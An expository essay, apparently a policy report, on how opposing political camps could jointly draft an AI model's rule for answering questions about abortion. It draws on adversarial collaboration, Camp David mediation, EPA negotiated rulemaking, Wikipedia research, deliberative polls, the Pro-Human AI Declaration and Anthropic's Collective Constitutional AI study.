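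The arbiter's role also needs to change. She should have the final say on how to run a test, but no vote on any clause of the rules. In a laboratory she can break ties about method, because a bad choice will weaken the study without deciding who is right. If she could break ties over whether a model should write "fetus" or "unborn child", she would in effect be writing the policy.

Experiments are useful to drafters because many arguments about wording are really predictions. These questions about Clause B, the equal-length answer, are ones that both camps could check:

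- Does the model follow it, or does one side's case keep coming out longer?
- Can opponents of abortion recognise their own case in the answer, and can supporters recognise theirs?
- Do people who read the answer shift towards one side, and does the order of the two cases affect this?
- Does the clause make the model refuse related questions, such as where to find a clinic or a crisis pregnancy centre?

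No experiment can settle the values themselves, or show whether a reader who shifts towards one side has been misled or well informed.

Tetlock and Mitchell, in *Unconscious Prejudice and Accountability Systems*, show how much a test should move someone who has committed to it. Their method is Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a claim is true after new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

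Suppose an opponent of abortion is 80% sure, or holds odds of 4 to 1, that Clause B will produce answers slanted against her side. Before the test, she agrees that a balanced result would be four times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right. If the result is balanced, her odds fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. If a separate test on the same terms also gives a balanced result, they fall to 1 to 4, or 20%. Tetlock and Mitchell use the same numbers for a scientist and note that such a turnaround is rare. Without a prior commitment, people find reasons to discount each unwelcome result, and two camps that see the same evidence may never converge.

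Agreeing on the probability still isn't enough, because people can differ over how much risk they will accept. Tetlock and Mitchell borrow a formula for this from the psychologist Robert MacCoun. Applied to the clause, a drafter should reject it when her probability that it is slanted exceeds

cost of rejecting a fair clause ÷ (cost of rejecting a fair clause + cost of adopting a slanted one)

If the opponent of abortion thinks that adopting a slanted clause would be three times as bad as rejecting a fair one, her threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. A drafter who mainly fears deadlock might reverse the weights, which gives 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. Suppose that after the tests both put the chance of slant at 50%. She votes no and he votes yes, though neither has misread the evidence. Tetlock and Mitchell would have each side declare its threshold before the test, so that nobody can quietly raise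 it after losing. Declaring thresholds also shows drafters when more testing is pointless. If a camp would reject the clause even at a 5% risk of slant, the disagreement is about values, and the drafters should go back to bargaining.

### Tetlock's doubt about political disputes

Tetlock has promoted adversarial collaboration for years, but he is less confident than Clark that it can handle every dispute. He told Berger that he had doubts about using it for disagreements with high policy stakes, where the players are "enmeshed with particular political constituencies". The two sides may fear different errors, demand more proof for unwelcome claims than welcome ones, and reserve the right to change their criteria later. He regards giving up that right as a moral commitment, and he isn't sure how to get both sides to make it.

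Abortion fits this description well, since an advocacy group that concedes anything may lose supporters. Kahneman faced a mild version of this pressure when he wrote a paper with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted. The paper took six or seven years, and both men had to overcome objections from their own "tribes", even though no election or law depended on the outcome.

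Chris Ferguson, a psychologist who has taken part in a couple of these projects, adds a moral obstacle in Clark and Ferguson's *Adversarial Collaborations*, an online exchange that also involved the psychologist Lee Jussim. He asks why you would work with someone you think is morally wrong on something that might lead to the wrong policy. In his experience, the method works best between people who like each other and are curious whether they are right. Jussim concedes most of this but says it is a practical difficulty that doesn't affect whether rivals ought to collaborate.

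Tetlock and Mitchell note the paradox that adversarial collaboration is least feasible when it is most needed. Scholars who respect each other and agree on methods can collaborate easily, but they will probably sort out their differences anyway. When the data are poor and each side has political allies who treat any concession as weakness, the method is hopeless. Tetlock and Mitchell expect the best returns in the "murky middle" between these extremes. Clark, Isch and colleagues, in *Assume a can opener*, similarly argue that including rival teams matters most in politically charged debates, where people may otherwise not speak freely.

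One reply to Tetlock's doubt is to ask a narrower question. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* (2026) warns that the method is likely to be less effective when people disagree mainly about values, but may still help if they can identify factual claims that both sides are willing to test. An experiment can't settle whether abortion should be legal, but it has a much better chance of showing whether Clause B produces answers that both camps find fair, because a developer can generate thousands of answers and show them to anyone.

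Some evidence suggests that narrowing works even on charged subjects. Tetlock and Mitchell wrote about whether unconscious racial prejudice causes discrimination at work, and they gave their proposal for a collaboration roughly a 50% chance of being quixotic. More than fifteen years later, Tetlock (2025) lists as in press a joint study by both men and several researchers from outside their camp. It covers a narrower question, how indirect measures of racial attitudes relate to discriminatory outcomes in a sample of White Americans. Jussim describes a joint attempt to repeat a famous experiment that had found bias against women applying for science jobs. Two collaborators expected the original result to fail, and two thought it more likely to hold up. The team found bias against men. Jussim doubts that this will persuade people who are already convinced.

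A narrower question improves the data, but abortion remains just as political. A camp could lose every test of Clause B and still refuse to sign, for instance because its members object to treating the other side's case as respectable. Tetlock's doubt therefore still applies to the final vote, but it applies less strongly to the earlier stage, when the drafters are arguing about what a clause would do.

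Drafters have an advantage over scientists because an AI developer can act as a central authority. Tetlock told Berger that the method ideally has a powerful authority who can press the parties to be reasonable, whereas Clark has had to rely on gentle persuasion. The developer controls the money, the timetable and the model, so it can insist on written predictions and a deadline. But it also has a commercial interest in the outcome, which is a good reason to give those powers to an arbiter it can't dismiss.

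### A model agreement for the abortion rule

The agreement below adapts the 2001 protocol for two camps and a developer. Everyone signs it before drafting begins. Its time and word limits are only suggestions.

1. Scope. We will write one clause on how the model answers an adult in the United States who asks whether abortion should be legal. We will not vote on what the law is or what medical research has found. Reviewers who have no vote on the clause will settle those points.

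2. Positions. Within two weeks, each camp will write a one-page statement of the other's position. A statement is finished when the camp it describes accepts it as fair. If the clause calls for a case from each side, each camp will write its own.

3. Arbiter. Both camps must approve the arbiter. The developer will pay her but cannot dismiss her. She will chair meetings, keep the record, run the tests and hold the data. She will decide disputes about how to run a test. She has no vote on the clause.

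4. Evidence. Before each test, each camp will tell the arbiter in writing what result it expects, what result would make it drop an objection, and how much risk of slant it will accept. After the first round, each camp may ask for one more test. The arbiter will publish all the results.

5. Deadline. We will vote within twelve weeks of signing, under the approval rule attached to this agreement. Only both camps together can extend the deadline, once, by two weeks. If no clause passes, the developer will apply the fallback, also attached.

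6. Dissent. Each camp may publish a dissent of up to 500 words beside the clause. Nobody else may edit it, and it does not delay the clause. Individual drafters may add their names to either camp's dissent.

7. Withdrawal. A camp may leave at any time by giving written reasons. The arbiter will publish those reasons with the test results so far. The remaining camp cannot adopt a clause alone.

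## Drafting between organised advocates

Once the camps have signed their ground rules, someone has to write the clause. The obvious method, in which each camp submits a draft and they bargain over the differences, would make every change to a camp's draft look like a defeat to its supporters. On abortion, it would probably produce the two versions of Clause A, each leading with its own camp's case, and weeks of argument about which to start from.

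### Working from one draft

Mediators often avoid this by keeping a single draft that belongs to neither side. Roger Fisher and William Ury described the method in their negotiation handbook, *Getting to Yes* (1981). The mediator first asks each side what it needs and why, without asking for any wording. She writes a rough draft, tells both sides that nobody is committed to it, and asks what is wrong with it. She keeps revising it and asking for criticism until she can't improve it further, and only then asks each side to accept or reject the whole text.

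President Carter's team worked this way with Egypt and Israel at Camp David in September 1978. The two leaders got on so badly that they hardly met after the third day, so the Americans carried the text between them. By Fisher and Ury's count, the text went through about 23 drafts in 13 days.

The method works partly because people find it easier to criticise a text than to make a concession. They also need to commit only once, at the end, when they can see what they would get in return.

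A first draft of the abortion rule might read, "The model presents both sides of the abortion debate at equal length." An opponent of abortion objects that she doesn't trust the model to make her case. A supporter objects that "the abortion debate" could cover a woman asking how abortion pills work, who only needs medical information. The second draft therefore lets each camp write its own case and applies only when someone asks whether abortion should be legal. Neither camp has given anything up so far. They still have to settle harder points, such as whose case comes first, but they have already agreed on most of the text.

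Whoever holds the draft has a good deal of power, because there are usually several texts that both sides could live with and she chooses which one to put to them. She shouldn't work for the developer. She also shouldn't be the arbiter from the model agreement, who would then be testing her own wording. (A language model can do the mediator's job too, as experiments with ordinary citizens have shown.)

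Government officials sometimes act as go-betweens. *Environmental Policy Can Happen*, an exploratory study based on interviews with people involved in rulemaking at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), describes "shuttle diplomacy", in which the agency reconciles opposing groups while it is still drafting a rule. But the EPA has its own goals for the rule, as an AI developer would.

### Agreeing on a rule but not on the reasons

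The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people with very different beliefs can settle on a rule by agreeing on what to do and leaving the deeper reasons open. Judges on the same court, for example, can agree that a defendant should win without sharing a theory of what the law is for.

Clause B, the equal-length answer, could attract support in the same way:

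- An opponent of abortion accepts it because many users would otherwise never hear the case for the unborn.
- A supporter of legal abortion accepts it because she thinks people should make up their own minds.
- A libertarian accepts it because he doesn't want a company steering anyone's politics.
- A campaigner on either side accepts it because she fears what the other camp would write if it got the chance.

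None of them has to say anything about the moral status of a fetus. Sunstein thought this had a moral advantage as well as a practical one, because people show each other respect when they don't needlessly attack each other's deepest commitments.

People who agreed on a clause for different reasons may disagree about a case it doesn't cover. Suppose a user writes that she is eight weeks pregnant and asks whether she should have an abortion. The opponent who wanted her case heard would probably like the model to present both sides here too. The supporter who wanted people to decide for themselves may think this woman needs someone to ask about her circumstances. Each is following the reason they signed. Drafters can reduce the problem by attaching worked examples, as the Model Spec does, but they can't foresee every question. Leaving out the reasons also deprives the model of guidance. Anthropic's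 constitution explains the thinking behind many of its rules so that the model can apply them to new situations, but four incompatible explanations would do little to help it do so.

Sunstein also described the reverse kind of agreement, in which people share a principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone agrees that murder is wrong, for instance, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. Such an agreement leaves whoever applies it to decide most of what it requires. A drafting panel can easily produce one by accident, because it looks like a success at the time.

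### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Americans from the left and right recently wrote a set of principles on AI together. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, organised the effort. FLI is best known for a 2023 open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most advanced systems for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

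*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), published in The Verge, reports that Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), recruited the participants and held a trial meeting in Manhattan. About 90 people then gathered at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, organisers who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president, and commentators from the pro-Trump media. FLI's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives the meeting's dates as January 26 to 28.

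FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that this was deliberate, because she had watched corporate interests dominate other events through their size and money. In 2017, by contrast, FLI brought together more than 100 technology figures at Asilomar in California. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the 23 principles from that meeting, and each has since led an AI company.

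Richardson's *Keep the Future Human*, written for an interfaith group that took part, describes the discussions. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president, opened by saying that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated, and that companies were racing to replace people. He wanted a declaration by the end of the meeting. Participants discussed whether AI would concentrate wealth and power, how it would affect human dignity, and how it would affect freedom and privacy. Those three questions closely match three of the declaration's five headings, so the organisers had set much of its structure in advance.

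Much of the wording also came from earlier sessions. FLI's announcement, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), says the coalition wrote the declaration in several workshops, met in New Orleans to ratify it, and finalised it afterwards. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped with the drafting but couldn't attend the meeting. This process resembles the single-draft method, except that the organisation holding the draft had strong views of its own.

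FLI published the declaration, which has 33 principles, on March 4. Nguyen reports that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular one. The early signers included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Obama's national security adviser. According to the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* website, 908 individuals and 313 organisations have now signed. The industry had no part in the drafting, but Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is among the signers. In Herrera's *Microsoft AI chief* (2026), he called on the top laboratories to coordinate on safety.

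The signers' reasons differ as much as Sunstein would expect. In Hardin's announcement, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace the family. The left-leaning campaign group Ekō asks people to sign the same text on its petition page, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), arguing that billionaires are treating the world as a laboratory. Weingarten told Nguyen that she wanted a coalition broad enough to make lawmakers nervous.

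Signing committed organisations to little, since signatories agree only with "the spirit of" the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the American union movement, added a statement with eight demands, including stronger bargaining rights, and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. The Project Liberty Institute signed but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work.

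Most of the 33 principles have little to do with how a chatbot should answer. They can be sorted as follows:

| Who would carry it out | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The model, through its behaviour policy | 6 | Don't pose as a human or a professional; don't flatter users into compulsive use |
| The model and its developer together | 9 | Accept prompt shutdown; don't exploit children's emotional attachment |
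| Companies or governments | 18 | No superintelligence until it is safe and has public support; criminal penalties for some executives |

Some of these placements are debatable, since a developer has to build an off-switch and also train the model not to resist it. But none of the principles covers what a model should do when a user asks about a subject that divides left and right. The closest one bars AI from curtailing freedom of speech or religious practice, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between Clauses A, B and C.

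### Why agreement came so easily

Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme who attended the meeting, told Nguyen that he was surprised by how quickly people agreed. The drafting method, the guest list and the choice of subject could each explain the quick agreement.

A poll suggests that much of the agreement existed already. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, after the New Orleans meeting. Offered two visions of AI, 80% preferred human control with strong oversight and 10% preferred fast development with light rules. Among Harris voters, 89% chose the first vision, as did 73% of Trump voters. Support for particular principles ranged from 69% for prohibiting superintelligence until it is safe to 85% for giving humans the authority to override AI systems. The choice between visions was rather loaded,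 because the first one also promised privacy, protection for children and corporate accountability, which gave voters other reasons to pick it. Even so, large majorities agreed without having attended workshops or heard a mediator.

The guest list probably explains much of the rest. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists about 100 people on its web page for the event. They include staff from the ACLU, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, but also 12 people from FLI and at least a dozen from other groups that work on AI risk. FLI has fierce critics in Silicon Valley and the White House, who argue, as Dawn notes, that its "doomerism" will slow innovation and help China. People with that view were missing. The guests came from opposing camps on most political questions, but nearly all were on the same side about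 how tightly to control AI.

The approval figure also combines the votes of all camps. With 90 people voting, 6% is about five people. If ten of the voters were conservatives, half of them could have opposed a principle that still passed with 94% approval. The result would have been more informative if each principle had needed a minimum share of the votes from each camp.

The organisers also benefited from leaving other issues out. Javorsky kept hearing participants say that they would not have "the luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless they got AI right. Setting those issues aside is a sensible way to build a coalition, but a behaviour policy has to address them because users ask about them. Allen told Nguyen that people see Musk's Grok as the "based" AI and Anthropic's as the "woke" one, but dismissed the distinction as meaningless. A panel writing political clauses would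 have to decide what that perception is based on.

Such alliances can be fragile. Humans First, one of the signatories, brought left and right together in a New York church hall in March, then relaunched a month later as a group for grassroots conservatives, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Its new leader, the Trump ally Amy Kremer, said the two sides worked in completely different ways and even used different vocabularies. Some Trump supporters suspect the relaunch was a way for wealthy AI-safety donors to reach conservatives, which Kremer denies. Spitfire News had reported that the organisers mostly avoided contested topics, such as age checks for chatbots, at a Manhattan town hall.

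The choice of participants and subject therefore seems to explain most of the agreement. The drafting method may have helped too. The best way to find out would be to try it with the same participants on a harder subject, which nobody has done.

### What happened when US agencies let rivals write rules

American regulators have decades of experience with opponents writing binding rules together. An agency normally writes a proposed rule itself, publishes it and invites comments. In a negotiated rulemaking, it first sets up a committee of regulated companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff to write the proposal. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese 1997) explains that the law defines consensus as unanimity, unless the committee unanimously agrees to accept something less. Every member therefore starts with a veto. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency usually publishes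 its text as the proposed rule and invites comments.

One forerunner was the National Coal Policy Project of the late 1970s, in which environmental groups and industry agreed on several hundred proposals about coal. Most never became law because nobody with the power to enact them had promised to. The Pro-Human AI Declaration also lacks such a promise.

Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised that it would save time and prevent lawsuits, because people would rarely sue over a rule they had helped write. Coglianese examined thirteen years of its use across all federal agencies and found little sign of either benefit. The EPA's negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, against about 3 years for its ordinary ones. Opponents challenged 6 of the agency's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall. He suggests that formal negotiation can create new conflicts.

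Both findings have weaknesses. Philip Harter, an early champion of the method, counted the cases again in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) and estimated the time saved at about a third. The lawsuit finding rests on only 12 rules. If half of them ended up in court, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. Agencies also chose which rules to negotiate, so the negotiated ones may have been easier or harder than average. The safest conclusion is that saving time is not a good reason to adopt joint drafting.

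Freeman and Langbein (2000), in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, replied that time and lawsuits were the wrong things to measure. They drew on a study by Langbein and Neil Kerwin of participants in negotiated and conventional EPA rulemakings. Those in the negotiated ones reported learning more, thought the rules were better and were more satisfied. This held for business, environmental groups and government. It also held after the researchers allowed for how much each participant's organisation gained from the rule, so people weren't simply pleased to have won. Two-thirds believed they had had a substantial effect on the outcome.

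Nearly all the participants (95%) named something they disliked. Smaller and poorer groups bore disproportionate costs, although this didn't seem to give richer groups more influence over the result. On an abortion panel, for example, a national advocacy group can pay a lawyer to attend for twelve weeks, but a network of parishes or clinic volunteers probably can't. The developer should cover the advocates' costs, and the arbiter should handle the money.

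Freeman and Langbein call this higher acceptance a "legitimacy benefit", but they define legitimacy as a rule's acceptability to the people who helped develop it. Almost none of a chatbot's users will have helped develop its rules, and the satisfaction of a few dozen negotiators doesn't show that millions of other people will accept the result. The lawsuits Coglianese studied show that a rule can still face opposition after a committee has agreed on it.

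Talks can also be useful when they fail. *The Role of Courts in Regulatory Negotiation* describes discussions between four industries and four unions over workers' exposure to benzene, which followed almost ten years of rulemaking and a Supreme Court case. The two sides made real progress but reached no final agreement, mostly for reasons outside the talks. Participants still thought the effort was worthwhile because they had learned what the other side needed. They did have an advantage over an abortion panel, because exposure limits are numbers and negotiators can often settle on one in between.

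### Wikipedia's mixed teams

Wikipedia offers evidence on a much larger scale. Its editors work on the same text, as in the single-draft method, but without a mediator. Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy, Eamon Duede and James Evans (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, analysed millions of edits to articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated editors' politics by whether they worked mostly on liberal or conservative topics, and checked the method with a survey. Teams with a balanced mix of committed liberals and conservatives wrote higher-quality articles than one-sided teams. The effect was strongest for political articles but also appeared in science. On the pages where editors discuss changes, the mixed teams argued at greater length and appealed to Wikipedia's written policies more often.

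This is encouraging for Clause B, which calls for something like a good encyclopedia entry on a dispute. But the editors chose their own articles, so the mixed teams may have attracted people unusually willing to work with opponents. The study also measured quality by Wikipedia's own standard, which rewards things like thorough coverage and good sourcing, and a well-sourced article can still annoy both camps. Finally, Wikipedia editors can change a sentence without anyone's consent, which members of a drafting panel with vetoes can't do.

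Perhaps the most useful finding is that Wikipedia's editors relied heavily on written policies. They had rules about neutrality and sources before any particular dispute began, and a signed agreement gives a drafting panel the same advantage.

### How vague wording buys signatures

When talks stall, the easiest way to get another signature is to make the text less specific. Diplomats do this on purpose. In 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict", without the word "the" before "territories". Israel has read this to mean some of the territories, and Arab states have read it to mean all of them. The omission helped the resolution pass, and the two sides have argued about it ever since.

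Camp David produced a fairly precise document and a vague one in the same 13 days. The first set out Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai peninsula and led just over six months later to a peace treaty that still holds. The second promised "full autonomy" to the inhabitants of the West Bank and Gaza without settling what that meant, and nobody ever carried it out. This was partly because the Palestinians had no seat at the talks, and partly because the vague wording allowed each government to have a different idea of what it had signed.

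Several phrases in the Pro-Human AI Declaration are open to different readings. One principle requires AI to be free from "perverse private or authoritarian interests". A union official could take that to mean employers who use AI to cut jobs, and a conservative broadcaster could take it to mean technology companies that suppress his views. Another principle would prohibit superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in", with no indication of how strong. Such ambiguity matters less in a statement meant to start a movement than in a behaviour policy.

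Compare two versions of the abortion clause:

- Before: "The model treats abortion fairly and respects the dignity of every person."
- After: "When an adult asks whether abortion should be legal, the model gives each camp's case as that camp wrote it. Neither case may be more than 10% longer than the other, and the model picks the order at random. It doesn't give a view of its own, even if the user asks for one."

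Almost anyone could sign the first version. An opponent of abortion would count the unborn child among "every person", and a supporter would think of the pregnant woman. Both versions of Clause A would arguably comply with it. The second version is easier to object to, because some opponents will refuse to treat abortion as a question with two respectable answers, and some supporters won't want the model to repeat claims they find insulting.

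Suppose each camp has 50 drafters. The first version gets 48 votes from one camp and 47 from the other, and the second, which is more specific, gets 28 and 30. The 58 votes for the second version are a better measure of how much the camps agree, because the 37 drafters who dropped out had never agreed to what it requires. Publishing the first version and announcing 95% support would overstate the camps' agreement.

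A vague clause also moves power to whoever interprets it. When a law is vague, courts interpret it, and they at least hear both sides and publish their reasons. When a behaviour policy is vague, the developer's staff interpret it as they write instructions for grading answers, and then the model itself does. After twelve weeks of negotiation, the camps would have handed the decision back to the company.

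The mediator can check for this before the vote by showing each camp separately the same 20 sample answers and asking which ones the clause allows. If the camps give the same verdict on 18 or 19 of them, they have agreed on a rule. If they match on only about half, roughly what chance would produce, the agreement covers only the wording, and she should go back to the draft.

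## Drafting with ordinary citizens

Ordinary citizens have no donors or members to answer to, so they can usually accept a compromise more easily than advocates can. AI developers have also been more willing to consult them than advocates. The main attempts have used moderated discussions, online votes on rules that participants suggest, surveys in which people rank a chatbot's answers, and AI models that mediate between people or represent them.

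These procedures differ most in how they handle disagreement. Organisers can require opposing camps to agree on a rule before adopting it, or they can pool everyone's answers and adopt whichever rule scores best. Pooling gives a minority no protection. In the earlier example of 100 drafters, Clause A, which leads with one camp's case, would pass under pooling with the support of only 4 of the 40 people in the other camp.

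### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised the deliberative poll to find out what people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) set out the method in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*:

1. Pollsters survey a random sample of the public before anyone has read or discussed anything.
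2. Participants receive a briefing with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee with differing views checks it first.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups. A moderator makes sure the group hears both sides and keeps her own view to herself.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Everyone answers the original survey again, in private.

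Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without the briefing or the discussions.

America in One Room, which tested the method on partisan disputes, brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. They met in groups of about 13 to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Another 844 voters formed the control group.

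The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, meaning that at least 15% of each party were at opposite ends of the scale and most members of each party who took a position leaned towards their own party's end. Stanford News (2021) reported that the parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26, with 19 of those shifts statistically significant, while the control group hardly changed.

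| Proposal | Gap between party averages, before | After | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.75 | 2.33 | Republicans 2.33 points against, Democrats 0.91 against |
| Continue DACA, which protects people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.10 | 3.14 | Republicans 1.47 in favour, Democrats 0.51 in favour |
| Require zero-emission cars, trucks and buses | 3.66 | 2.94 | Democrats 0.82 against, Republicans barely |
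| Adopt a Green New Deal | 4.59 | 4.98 | Neither party significantly |

The parties often moved closer together without meeting in the middle. On refugees and DACA, both moved in the direction Democrats already favoured, and Republicans moved further. On zero-emission vehicles, Democrats moved towards the Republican position. A Republican who saw only the immigration results might suspect that the briefings were slanted. Experts from opposing sides had checked them, and more than 90% of participants in each party strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. But people may not notice a slant in a briefing on a subject they know little about. An abortion panel would face the same suspicion if most of the change in opinion came from one camp.

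Fishkin doesn't ask participants to reach a joint decision or vote, even by a show of hands, because he wants to know what each person thinks without pressure to go along with the others. But his results can show what would have happened if a proposal had needed support from half of each party. Before the weekend, continuing DACA would have failed, with support from 89% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans. Afterwards, it would have passed, with 95% and 61%.

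That is probably the most encouraging result in this area for joint drafting, since it suggests that discussion can keep a proposal from being vetoed. But the five topics didn't include abortion, and people may hold their views on it more firmly than those on visas or tax.

Discussion seems to be essential. In earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their minds little or not at all. A developer that only sent out a balanced briefing and asked for comments would probably see just as little change.

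NORC, the research organisation that recruited the sample, reports in *America in One Room* that participants also warmed to the other party, Democrats by 13 points and Republicans by 14. The change in political views may not have lasted. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) describes the moderation as a short-run effect and asks readers why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". This matters less if the panel votes before it goes home, but a drafter who changes her mind again six months later will be little help in defending the clause.

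### Stanford's forums with AI companies

Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has since worked with companies to apply the method to AI. An early forum on chatbots, held with Meta, involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*.

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran what it calls the first industry-wide forum. The topic was AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. The lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, met on an online platform that uses AI to help run the discussions. Academics and nonprofit groups checked the briefings.

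Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. These preferences are sensible and fairly easy for a company to accept. Participants did not have to decide any issue on which American liberals and conservatives have organised against each other.

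A later forum with Meta covered AI wearables, such as smart glasses that can record their surroundings. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab recruited 300 Americans and 250 Indians. Both groups strongly supported letting users control when the devices collect data. Americans wanted individuals to decide how to use wearables in public, while Indians slightly preferred that the government set the rules. The lab's summary breaks down the results by country but not by political camp, so it doesn't show whether any finding had support from both sides in either country.

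The companies decide what to do with the results. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the participants' input "considered feedback", and neither Meta nor Stanford mentions a commitment to adopt any of it. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said more companies would join another forum later in 2026.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, let about 1,000 Americans propose rules for AI behaviour. Participants in a deliberative poll, by contrast, respond to proposals written by others. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the researchers turned the Americans' answers into a constitution and trained a model on it.

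The organisers recruited 1,002 adults who were broadly representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who hadn't read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without that filter had attracted spam. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants normally had to vote on 30 statements before adding one.

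The public contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and rules that training couldn't put into effect, such as one requiring the AI to report illegal activity.

Polis then clustered participants by their voting records, which produced two groups. Each statement received a score that combined the two groups' levels of agreement, so a large group couldn't outvote a small one. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, which required at least 72% of each group to agree.

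This is close to joint approval, and a higher bar than the 70% of each camp that led to gridlock in the first abortion example. The organisers wanted the public constitution to have as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own, so that training would go smoothly, and they went down the ranking until they had 95. They didn't choose the bar as a standard of agreement, and if Anthropic's text had been twice as long, statements with much weaker support would have got in.

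The software sorted participants into the two groups by their votes on chatbot rules, so the groups weren't political camps either. The researchers didn't break down the results by demographic group. Opponents of abortion would count as a group only if they also voted differently from everyone else on matters like politeness and privacy. Otherwise, the software would scatter them across both groups, and neither group's vote would protect them.

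#### What the public text left out

Two of the opening statements failed because the groups disagreed about them. One would have had the AI put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. The other would have had it put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. The resulting rules include neither statement, so they take no position on this familiar political divide.

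Other statements had too little support overall, including proposals that AI should have emotions, that it should be an ordained minister, and that developers should not train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Less than two years later, an executive order made that last objection the basis of federal purchasing policy, which shows that a position can do badly in a vote of 1,000 people and still have powerful political backing.

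The abortion clauses would have disappeared in the same way. In the earlier example, 55% of one camp and 60% of the other supported Clause B, the equal-length answer, both well below 72%. The public constitution would have contained nothing specific about abortion, so the model would have had to rely on its general principles.

One of those principles favours the response that gives balanced and objective information reflecting "all sides of a situation". It sounds like Clause B, but it leaves open whether the two sides get equal space and whether the model may add its own view. Other principles are vaguer still, favouring the response that is "most acceptable", "most worthwhile" or "more convenient". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it. They didn't tell the model what to do when principles conflict, as when one calls for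 answering questions "without filter" and another for refusing advice on unlawful acts.

The finished public text had 75 principles, and Anthropic's own constitution had 58. *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, published by Anthropic, prints both and estimates that about half the concepts and values overlap. The public text puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what the AI should do than what it should avoid. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's four principles about not offending non-Western audiences, although the organisers had offered a similar statement at the start. One can hardly expect American participants to protect users in other countries.

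#### How the trained model performed

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public text and the other Anthropic's. Their general ability was almost identical. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 72.4% for the other model, and 85.6% on school mathematics problems, compared with 85.2%.

The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a bias test, including age, race, religion and disability. The test gives a model a question with too little information to answer it, then checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the text's emphasis on accessibility.

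Human raters also compared the models' answers, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Their ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness. The difference on a second measure just reached statistical significance, but the paper labels that measure "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did better.

The political results are more relevant to a drafting panel. The researchers compared the models' answers to opinion-poll questions with those of real Americans. Both models' answers were closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives, and changing the constitution made no measurable difference to this. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative, than the other model's were. The researchers think this is because the public model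 more often declined to give an opinion.

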